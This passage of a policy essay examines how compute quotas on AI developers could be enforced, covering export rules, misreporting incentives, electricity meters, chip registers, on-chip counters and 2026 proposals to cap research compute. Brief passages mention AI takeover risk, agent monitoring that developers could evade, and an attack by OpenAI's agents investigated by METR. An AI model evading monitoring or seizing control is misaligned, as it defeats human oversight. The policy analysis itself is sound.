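Small orders were exempt from licensing. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The limit covered purchases from all sellers together, and BIS treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a firm couldn't multiply its exemption by setting up subsidiaries. *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, explains that the chips couldn't go through distributors and that the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit. But 30 unrelated companies could have imported 51,000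 H100s in a year, more than a country's entire allocation, without any of them counting against that allocation.

Companies with their own ceilings or a worldwide authorisation had to report twice a year how many chips they had, what type they were and which data centres they were in. They also had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them on site. Those with country ceilings had to list their customers as well.

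None of these quotas was tradable, so they had no market price. A country that didn't want its 50,000 chips couldn't sell its allocation to a neighbour, and a company couldn't sell the unused part of its quota.

Most of the duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced days earlier that it would withdraw the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule is an example of how a government might count computing capacity, but it provides no evidence of how companies would have behaved under the quotas.

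A volume limit returned in January 2026, when BIS began considering licences for sales to China of chips as powerful as the H200. For each product, a seller could ship to China no more than half the total TPP it shipped to US customers. A seller that supplied a million H200s to US customers could send 500,000 to China, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary quota country over three years. The limit applied to each seller's shipments, so it didn't cap how many chips any one Chinese developer could own.

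### What a firm can still misreport

Under a capacity quota, a developer needs permits for the chips it has, however it uses them. It therefore gains nothing by deleting usage logs or calling inference "training", though it can still lie about its equipment.

| Limit | False claim that would pay | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of computing | The chips ran for fewer hours, or did exempt work | Records made at the time |
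| A boiler's capacity | The exhaust is cleaner than it normally is | Emissions on days the owner didn't expect a test |
| Chips in a country or company | The chips are elsewhere, broken or someone else's | The chips and their ownership |
| Share of chips held abroad | The company has more chips at home | Chips at home as well as abroad |

The rule in the last row gives companies a reason to overreport their chips instead of underreporting them. If a company may keep only 7% of its chips in a country and has 80,000 there, it needs about 1.14 million in total to comply. If it has only a million, it can appear to comply by reporting 143,000 chips at home that don't exist. The limit on sales to China gives sellers a similar reason to exaggerate their American sales.

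The Diffusion Rule also stopped counting chips against a company's ceiling once they were lost, broken or resold. A company could therefore make room for new chips by reporting that old ones had failed. A stricter regulator could keep counting a chip until the owner produced the broken chip or proved who had bought it. This would work like the American rule on missing pollution data, since a chip the company couldn't account for would still count against its ceiling.

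If manufacturers gave the regulator a list of every chip sold, inspectors could ask each owner to show them its chips, which is much easier than searching for undeclared ones. Inspectors would still have to visit, unless the chips had built-in location verification.

Ownership is harder to establish than location, and the owner may not be the user. A developer that isn't allowed more chips can rent them from a company that is. To address this, a regulator could count all the chips a developer can use, even if someone else owns them.

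### Catching diverted chips

Export controls depend on officials being able to find out who ends up with a chip, what they use it for and whether they pass it on. Ansari points out that the controls don't give officials a way to do this. Investigators often have to work backwards from sales that look suspicious.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The department had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China through a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. Those charges are allegations, and prosecutors didn't claim that all of the servers reached China.

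The detection probability can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many chips investigators missed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The network in the December case handled about 5,300 chips, assuming a rough price of $30,000 each. That is about 4% of the middle estimate but more than half of the lowest one, and the case and the estimates cover periods that only partly overlap.

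The uncertainty matters because the fines aren't enormous compared with the goods. For a large shipment, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction. If a smuggler makes a profit of 30% on the chips, the fine alone deters the sale only when:

detection probability × 2 ≥ 0.3

Investigators would therefore have to catch at least 15% of shipments. Prison sentences of up to 20 years add a lot to the deterrent for the people involved, but a company set up for a single deal may have no money left to pay a fine.

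A domestic chip quota would in some ways be easier to enforce than export controls. Inspectors could visit data centres without another government's permission, and a large AI developer has much more to lose than a short-lived trading company. But if developers could escape the quota by moving chips abroad, the regulator would face the same diversion problem as BIS.

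## Ways to measure compute use without relying on the developer's word

An inspector can count a developer's chips to work out the most compute the developer could have used in a year. Actual use also depends on how long the chips ran and, if allowances are in FLOP, on how much of their capacity they used while running. Cloud companies, electricity suppliers and chip makers each have some of this information.

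### Chips, time, speed and utilisation

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × utilisation

This formula is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help developers work out whether a model crosses the AI Act's compute thresholds. Peak speed is the fastest rate a chip can reach in theory, and utilisation is the share of that rate it achieves in practice.

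An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion FLOP a second. If 10,000 of them run for a whole year, or 31.5 million seconds, the result depends on utilisation:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.6 million | 0.94 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 40% | 87.6 million | 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 50% | 87.6 million | 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

An inspector can check GPU-hours by counting chips and finding out when they ran. Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on the software. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts it at 20% to 60% for training language models. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. A developer that achieved 50% utilisation but claimed 40% would underreport its FLOP by a fifth, even if it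 reported its GPU-hours accurately.

The auditor also needs to know the number format, since chips typically calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Existing tools can't divide a chip's utilisation between two programs running on it at once. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. But then the developer would calculate the averages that the auditor is supposed to check.

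A quota in GPU-hours, with a fixed conversion rate for each type of chip, avoids most of this. But better software would loosen the cap. A developer that raised utilisation from 30% to 50% would get two-thirds more computation from the same allowances.

Training compute can also be estimated from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For most language models, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (a number that the model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this rule gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly less than the 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> from a more detailed calculation.

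An auditor can check each method against the other. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need 29 days at peak speed to do that much computation, or 72 days at 40% utilisation. If a developer reported using the same chips for only 45 days to train the same model, its utilisation would have to be 64%. That is above the usual range, so the auditor would have reason to look for unreported hours.

The second method requires the developer to reveal the size of its model and training data, which it may regard as trade secrets. It also works only for training runs that the developer admits to. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it reveals less about how a developer trains its models.

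### A 30% margin of error

The European Commission lets developers use any method of estimating compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is wide partly because developers may have to estimate a model's compute before they finish training it.

Such a margin would be far too loose for a quota. A developer that used 130 units could report 100 and still be within the margin. Knowingly underreporting would break the rules, but a regulator would struggle to prove that the developer knew. If every developer did the same, total use could reach 1,300 units under a cap of 1,000.

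A quota regulator could insist on a smaller margin, because firms would report after the year ended and could use actual running times. It would still have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate before investigating and, as with any imprecise check, would risk accusing honest firms.

### Which computing counts

Even perfect meters wouldn't settle how much compute went into a model, because developers do much more than one final training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, with a few exceptions. The Commission's list is narrower in some ways and broader in others. Both were written for thresholds on individual models, so the last column shows how a yearly quota on all compute might treat the same activities.

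| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Yearly quota on all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Counts | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model to help train this one | Need not count | Counts | Counts in the year it happens |
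| Building on someone else's free, open model | The original training counts | The original training doesn't count | Only the new work counts |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Need not count | Exempt if it only reduces risk | Counts |
| Answering customers' requests | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

Casper and colleagues use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show that a narrow rule can miss relevant compute. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the cost of training a more powerful model that helped to teach it. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out discarded versions of a model. If such work is exempt, a developer can shift more of its compute there.

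A yearly quota on all compute avoids many of these arguments. A failed experiment uses allowances when it runs, whichever model it was for. The main difficulty is work that a developer buys from someone else. If Tern, the invented developer, pays a rival to generate training data, one of them should surrender allowances, but not both. The simplest rule is that whoever runs the chips surrenders the allowances.

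That rule fails if the seller is in a country without a quota. Tern might not know how much compute the seller used, but Tern's payments would leave an auditable record. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate the compute from market prices. Suppose Tern pays $1 million and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The seller probably used no more than 500,000 GPU-hours, unless it was selling at a loss or had much cheaper chips.

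Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. A quota might need some exemption too, since developers short of allowances could cut back on safety tests. But an exemption would give developers a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, and the regulator would again have to sort compute by purpose.

They also want itemised accounts, with a justification for every exemption and estimate. This would help enforcement, because an auditor can disprove a specific claim, such as the running time of one cluster, more easily than a yearly total.

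### What exists today

Several kinds of record could replace the developer's own figures. Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways to govern AI hardware and rates the feasibility of each. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or production systems exist, while "near-term" methods still need engineering work. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The table gives his ratings for the methods most relevant to a quota.

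| Method | Who would hold the record | What it misses | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and machine data | Cloud company | Chips that developers run themselves | Currently deployable |
| Customer identity checks | Cloud company | Use spread over several providers | Near-term |
| Electricity metering | Electricity supplier or site owner | What the chips computed | Currently deployable for rough detection |
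| Site inspection | Regulator | Activity between visits | Currently deployable |
| Chip register | Regulator | How long each chip ran | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Operator of the checking servers | How long each chip ran | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | Chip, read by the regulator | Older chips | Requires R&D |
| Licences that run out | Body that issues them | Older chips | Requires R&D |

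A regulator could therefore start with bills, meters and inspections, but the methods that would measure computation most directly aren't ready.

### Records that cloud companies already keep

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines which of a cloud company's records a customer could falsify. Customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing records, which show what hardware they rented and for how long. They could distort data on power, network traffic and chip activity by changing how their programs run, but this would probably make the programs slower. They can also fake many of the details they give about their identity.

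Billing records give an upper limit on a customer's compute, because the chips may have been idle for part of the time. Many chips also have counters that track activity, such as the number of instructions executed, and these give a closer estimate. A quota in GPU-hours could instead count every hour rented. Customers would then use up allowances on idle chips, which would encourage them to return chips they didn't need.

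If a quota treats training and inference differently, the regulator also has to tell them apart. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A cloud company can see all of this without reading the customer's code.

It is less clear how reliable such a judgement would be. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten types of AI job with 95% accuracy, but it wasn't separating training from inference. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even if the same accuracy held in practice, a company with 200 large jobs a year would mislabel about ten. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these methods against customers who try to disguise their work.

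Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference, because some newer training methods have the model produce large numbers of answers and learn from the best ones. Much of that computing looks like inference. Heim and colleagues recommend asking customers to declare what each large job is for, checking the declarations automatically, and investigating doubtful cases.

### Adding up one customer's accounts

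A regulator can undercount a developer's compute even when every cloud bill is accurate. Suppose Tern uses 50 units from one cloud company, 40 from a second, and 20 from a third through a subsidiary. If nobody connects the subsidiary to Tern, the regulator will count only the first two bills and conclude that Tern used 90 units instead of 110.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers check who ultimately owns or controls the accounts of customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models, as banks have to do to combat money laundering. There are few such customers, so the checks could be thorough. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers would also count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a limit. Under a quota, every provider would have to send its totals to one regulator.

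### When the cloud company and the developer are partners

Cloud records are most useful when the cloud company has nothing to gain from a false report. But Google runs AI data centres for its own products, and Heim and colleagues note that OpenAI has close financial ties to Microsoft, as Anthropic does to Amazon. They warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both benefit if the developer progresses faster.

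They would treat a company's own use of its data centres like a customer's, so the company couldn't escape the rules by calling the work internal. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and requiring large compute providers to hold a licence that a regulator could withdraw. These measures would make lying riskier, but they wouldn't produce an independent record of compute use.

A 2023 executive order required companies in the United States to report computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The government revoked the order in January 2025. The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would have been a tenth of the size that required a report. A quota would need a much lower threshold, or developers could leave many smaller sites out of their reports.

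### What an electricity meter can prove

Chips can't run without power, and large sites already have meters. A regulator can turn a meter reading into a range of GPU-hours:

GPU-hours = electricity used ÷ electricity per GPU-hour

Suppose the electricity meter at a site full of H100s records 84 million kilowatt-hours in a year. Assume that an hour of work on one chip takes 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatt-hours, including cooling and other equipment. The chips then ran for 52.5 million to 70 million GPU-hours. If the developer reported 40 million, it would have to explain where the rest of the electricity went, but the meter reading alone couldn't disprove a report of 55 million.

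The result is much less precise in FLOP. If utilisation was somewhere between 30% and 50%, the same reading could mean anything from 0.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Heim and colleagues point out that the chips' power use doesn't rise linearly with their output. Idle chips also draw some power. A regulator could narrow the range by running test jobs on the same equipment and measuring the electricity they use.

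To estimate compute from electricity use, the regulator also has to know the type of chip, because more efficient chips do more computation with the same electricity. A site with its own generators would need meters on them too, because its electricity supplier would record only part of its use.

Electricity use can help find sites that a developer hasn't declared, and infrared images can show the heat that data centres give off. But other computers, such as those that simulate the climate, can look similar. Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings from other work would look like AI training, so a suspicious reading is a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove a violation.

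### Finding the chips

A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip, from manufacture to destruction. Fewer than two dozen plants made chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, so a government could build the register from the sales records of a small number of manufacturers. Customs data can already be used to find unusual shipments.

A remote check could confirm that a chip was still in roughly the right place. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

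maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server after two milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of that server. Ordinary internet delays make chips seem farther away than they are, so the system would need several dozen servers around the world. Ansari cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years, far less than sending inspectors to every site. However, a dishonest owner might try to fake the replies, and the method hasn't been tested on a large scale.

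### Chips that count their own work

The most direct method would be for each chip to count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. They might still be useful for a domestic quota if developers cooperated and auditors checked the counts against other records.

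He describes two sturdier designs. The first spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Disabling them all would be hard, but every circuit would be physically exposed. The second puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it would monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The case is easier to protect, but if someone broke into it, the whole system would fail. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip.

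Either design could also enforce a limit. The regulator would issue a digital licence for a set amount of computation, and the chip would count down as it worked. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner got another. One proposal would cut the chip's speed to 1% of normal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences and tamper-proof limits on FLOP in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on training.

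These licences could serve as the allowances in a tradable quota. Tern would load licences for 100 units of compute onto its chips and would have to buy more before it could use a 101st. It would have no year-end report to falsify, and an excess-use penalty would be almost unnecessary. Unused licences could carry over to the next year, or expire if the regulator didn't want banking.

To cheat, the owner would then have to tamper with the chip instead of the report. Ansari argues that protection against companies doesn't have to be perfect, as long as cheating costs more than complying. If an allowance for one GPU-hour cost 50 cents, a chip that ran all year would need $4,380 worth of allowances, so the cost of tampering with it, including the expected sanction, should be higher than that. A flaw that let someone unlock thousands of chips at once would be much more dangerous than an expensive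 attack on a single chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. Until then, developers could keep using older chips, so a regulator couldn't rely on built-in counters alone in the first years of a quota.

### Using two records at once

Each record allows a range of possible totals. To avoid contradicting any of them, a dishonest developer has to report at least the highest of their lower limits:

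lowest believable report = highest of the lower limits

Suppose the site in the electricity example really used 62 million GPU-hours. With only the meter reading, the regulator could not rule out that the site held older chips that took two kilowatt-hours to match one H100-hour, so the developer could report as little as 42 million H100-hours. A chip register would rule this out by proving that the site held only H100s. Job logs copied to the regulator as the work happened, and accurate to within 5%, would narrow the range further.

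| What the regulator has | Lowest believable report | What the developer could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | 42 million GPU-hours | 32% |
| Meter and chip register | 52.5 million | 15% |
| Meter, register and job logs | 58.9 million | 5% |

The register is useful here even though it says nothing about how long the chips ran, because it makes the meter reading more precise.

More records also raise the chance of catching a lie. If one check has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden unit and another has a 40% chance, together they have:

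1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%

With allowances at $10, the sanction needed to deter Tern from hiding a unit falls from $33 with the first check alone to about $17 with both. This assumes the checks fail independently. If Tern controls both records, the second check adds little.

A secret data centre could escape both checks, so at least one record should not depend on the developer's own list of sites. If chip makers had sold a developer 12,000 H100s but inspectors found only 10,000, the other 2,000 could provide up to 17.5 million GPU-hours a year. The regulator could charge the developer for all those hours until the developer accounted for the chips. Erben and colleagues also list whistleblower protection as a way to find undeclared training runs.

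### Privacy and surveillance

A government with detailed records of computing could learn a lot about people and companies. Ansari lists loss of privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power as risks. A corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip register, and established AI companies could try to shape the rules to keep out competitors. The danger is greater with chips that someone can switch off remotely, and countries that import them would have good reason to object if another government controlled the switch.

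Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checking individual inference requests directly affects users' privacy, whereas a record of a training run usually reveals much less about them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness shouldn't have to worry that a quota inspector will read the question.

The main reply to the privacy objection is that a quota on all compute doesn't require anyone to read users' questions. The regulator needs to know how many hours the chips ran, which cloud companies already record for billing. Heim and colleagues would limit closer checks to the few customers who use enormous amounts of compute. Under their plan, cloud companies could keep detailed records private and contact the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would suit an investigation of one training run, but a quota would require the companies to report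 at least their customers' yearly totals.

Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can prove certain facts about a job without revealing the code or data. In principle, a developer could use this to prove how much compute it had used. But according to Ansari, it doesn't yet work for jobs spread across many chips, which rules out the largest training runs.

The reply is persuasive for yearly totals but weaker for detailed logs. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even technical data about chip activity could reveal something about a customer's data. A rival could also infer from a developer's hourly electricity use when a large training run had started. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing only yearly totals and severely punishing officials who leaked the detailed figures.

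Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. A government that wants its quota to cover only some uses, or to exempt safety research, would therefore have to accept either more surveillance or more underreporting.

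## Verified compute disclosures and the 2026 plan to cap research compute

A quota that covers only some uses of compute needs a record of what each job was for. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published two related proposals. Under the first, developers would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the figures. Under the second, each developer would keep its research on more capable models below a fixed share of its compute. Neither proposal includes allowances to trade or bank, but the first describes the reporting that a quota on selected uses would need.

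Lifland wants developers to start with the disclosures because he thinks almost every plan to slow AI depends on them. Even if a government didn't restrict training and only required developers to monitor their AI agents, a developer could turn the monitoring off on machines that inspectors didn't know about, so the inspectors would still need an account of all its compute. He also argues that delaying training runs isn't enough, because developers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and progress could jump when the government next approved a run. Slowing the research itself would avoid this "software overhang", but only if auditors can tell how much compute goes into research. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

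### From job logs to a public report

Under the scheme Larsen and Dean describe, each developer first builds a database of every job on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible, along with other details that depend on the job.

| Type of job | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research | Code and data, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
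| Answering customers | Model, amount of text, whether the answers feed into training, and the conversation itself unless the developer has agreed not to keep it |
| The developer's own use of its models | Model, amount of text, usually the conversation, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, amount of text, and the jobs it watches |

The links between jobs can help an auditor decide what to ask about. For example, a developer might describe some internal use as safety testing when the log lists several training jobs launched by that use.

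The developer then converts all the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and publishes its conversion rates. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s and a developer counts it as two, the total omits a fifth of that chip's work. Published rates would let outsiders notice when two developers counted the same chip differently.

Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with invented, rounded figures for a developer before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research.

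| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This broad definition helps the auditor because a developer can't exempt a job just by citing a safety benefit. But Larsen and Dean admit they can't draw a precise boundary.

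Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use. As with safety tests, exempting this compute would encourage labs to mislabel other work as monitoring, while counting it would discourage monitoring. An auditor could at least use the log to check that each monitor had a real job to watch.

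Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a report every two weeks. Each report would include the shares, the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

A random sample can expose false labels without anyone reading the whole log. Let m be the share of this compute that the developer has mislabelled, and r the chance that a reader recognises a mislabelled project from its description. The chance that one report exposes a false label is then:

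1 − (1 − r × m)<sup>30</sup>

The table assumes that readers recognise one mislabelled project in five.

| Share mislabelled | Sample contains a mislabelled project | Readers recognise one in a single report | Readers recognise one within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 6% | 79% |
| 5% | 79% | 26% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 96% | 45% | Over 99% |

The last column is optimistic because it treats all 26 reports as independent. Readers who missed a well-disguised project in March would probably miss it again in April. The auditor would also have to draw the sample and check the descriptions against the log.

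Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it lists compute allocation among three measurements that it wants outside evaluators to monitor. Safety work took about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July, and research done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The safety figure happens to match Larsen and Dean's first example, in which other research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research. But these are Anthropic's own estimates for a single week, and they are shares of its research compute, so an auditor enforcing a cap on research as a share of all compute would also need the total.

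### A cap of 15%

Larsen and Dean would cap capabilities research at 15% of a developer's compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems would rapidly build more capable successors, by a year. Nobody can check this estimate against experience, because no such explosion has happened. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable system, such as Plan A.

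A limit on a share also loosens as developers buy more chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If a developer's total compute doubled every year, its research compute would be back at the old level after:

log(64/15) ÷ log(2) = 2.1 years

A fixed limit in GPU-hours wouldn't loosen in this way. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research. It argues that data-centre bans and six-month pauses in training would have significant downsides.

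The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of ideas, acknowledges another weakness. A constant share provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although that time would be more valuable later, when the risks are higher and AI can help with safety research. The group would ideally limit each company's estimated risk instead. But risk estimates depend on the assessor's judgement, while breaches of a compute limit are more clear-cut, so a government could more easily use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked.

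That earlier post proposed minimum shares of 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Developers would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A developer that labeled capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. This would discourage mislabeling, leaving less for auditors to catch. However, developers might keep their best code out of safety research to avoid publishing it, so the group would start with a safety research minimum of perhaps 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

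Compute for safety research could also come from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking it from capabilities research. Taking compute from customers early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed starting probability. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. Because the starting probabilities are assumptions, the comparison is more informative than the figures. It weakens the case for a research cap if the aim is only to increase safety research. But Larsen and Dean want to delay new capabilities, which taking compute from customers doesn't do.

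The 2026 plan to cap research compute would also leave the chips in place, so a developer could switch them back to research if the cap ended. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to Plan A, under which countries would build up huge amounts of compute while software progress was paused. If the agreement collapsed, that compute could make an intelligence explosion much faster.

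ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* addresses another common objection, that China would overtake American developers. It concludes that limits on compute would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. Slowing American developers would therefore slow Chinese developers too.

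### Waiting periods and voluntary reports

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. They would first decide at what point automated AI research becomes severely risky. The government would encourage developers to move resources to safer work only after they passed that point. Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to share data on how far they have automated their research, but oppose a legal duty to publish it, which they would reserve for matters like risk management and safety incidents. This approach would make the data easier to get from willing developers, but a regulator couldn't base a quota on figures that developers were free to withhold. The full report from the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, also recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research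 on verification, both of which would help a quota work.

Developers have proposed limits of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, asks for laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), one of these limits could make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down wasn't enough and called again for a ban.

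To check a waiting period, an inspector would have to compare two dates and, as Lifland points out, make sure that no internal job was running the restricted model. Comparing the dates is simple, but checking internal jobs requires an account of all the developer's compute, as checking a research cap does.

OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Tracking it would measure the results of research, whatever mix of compute and better algorithms produced them. Auditors wouldn't have to sort computing jobs by purpose, but they would need to know about every model and test it themselves.

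### Whether auditors could rely on the labels

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give developers strong reasons to cheat. They claim that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under such a cap. That figure rests on their own argument about how well the extra measures would work, and nobody had tested it under a binding cap when they published it. They released the plan quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any of its details.

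Even if the figure is right, its effect depends on whether it is a percentage of all compute or only of research compute. If auditors missed research amounting to 6% of all compute, a developer that reported research at the 15% cap could really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If they missed 6% of the research compute, the true share would be only about 16%.

The group's suggested safeguards rely heavily on auditors with extensive access inside each company and whistleblowers with legal protection. Developers would also agree not to train on customer data or buy data that other companies had generated with AI. Larsen and Dean would require each developer to state in every report that it wasn't using outside compute for research or misclassifying its own, which would make a false report hard to defend as a misunderstanding.

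Others doubt that totals for each category can ever be enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a verification plan on LessWrong, argues that the split between training and inference isn't enough to show whether a developer is following the rules. It calls for evidence about every job, recorded so that the developer can't later swap it for evidence about a different job. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that the necessary tools aren't ready to use, though he describes himself as a non-expert and wrote the overview partly with AI.

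For now, auditors depend on access, which developers have only partly given. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. But he says the companies haven't provided the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Arms-control negotiators faced the same conflict. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have made cheating harder to hide but spying easier. Each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, not by technical calculation. A government adopting a compute cap would have to make the same kind of decision about a 6% error.

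Qualified auditors are also in short supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for many more, with credible oversight and clear liability rules. A California bill, SB 813, would certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Larsen and Dean's cap would start a year earlier. Stan also reports that OpenAI paid for the computing credits when the evaluation group METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. This is a concern because auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the plants they audited no longer paid them.

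Six American companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The promise concerns model safety, so these auditors wouldn't necessarily look at compute.

### What a false report would cost

Larsen and Dean want developers to publish their compute figures in documents where false statements can be penalized. They would start with SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers would include the compute disclosures in this framework. The law sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation and exempts honest mistakes if the developer had reasonable grounds for its statement.

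The developer also writes its own framework, so it can leave the disclosures out. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* calls that framework weaker and complains that it has no binding rules on the models Anthropic uses internally.

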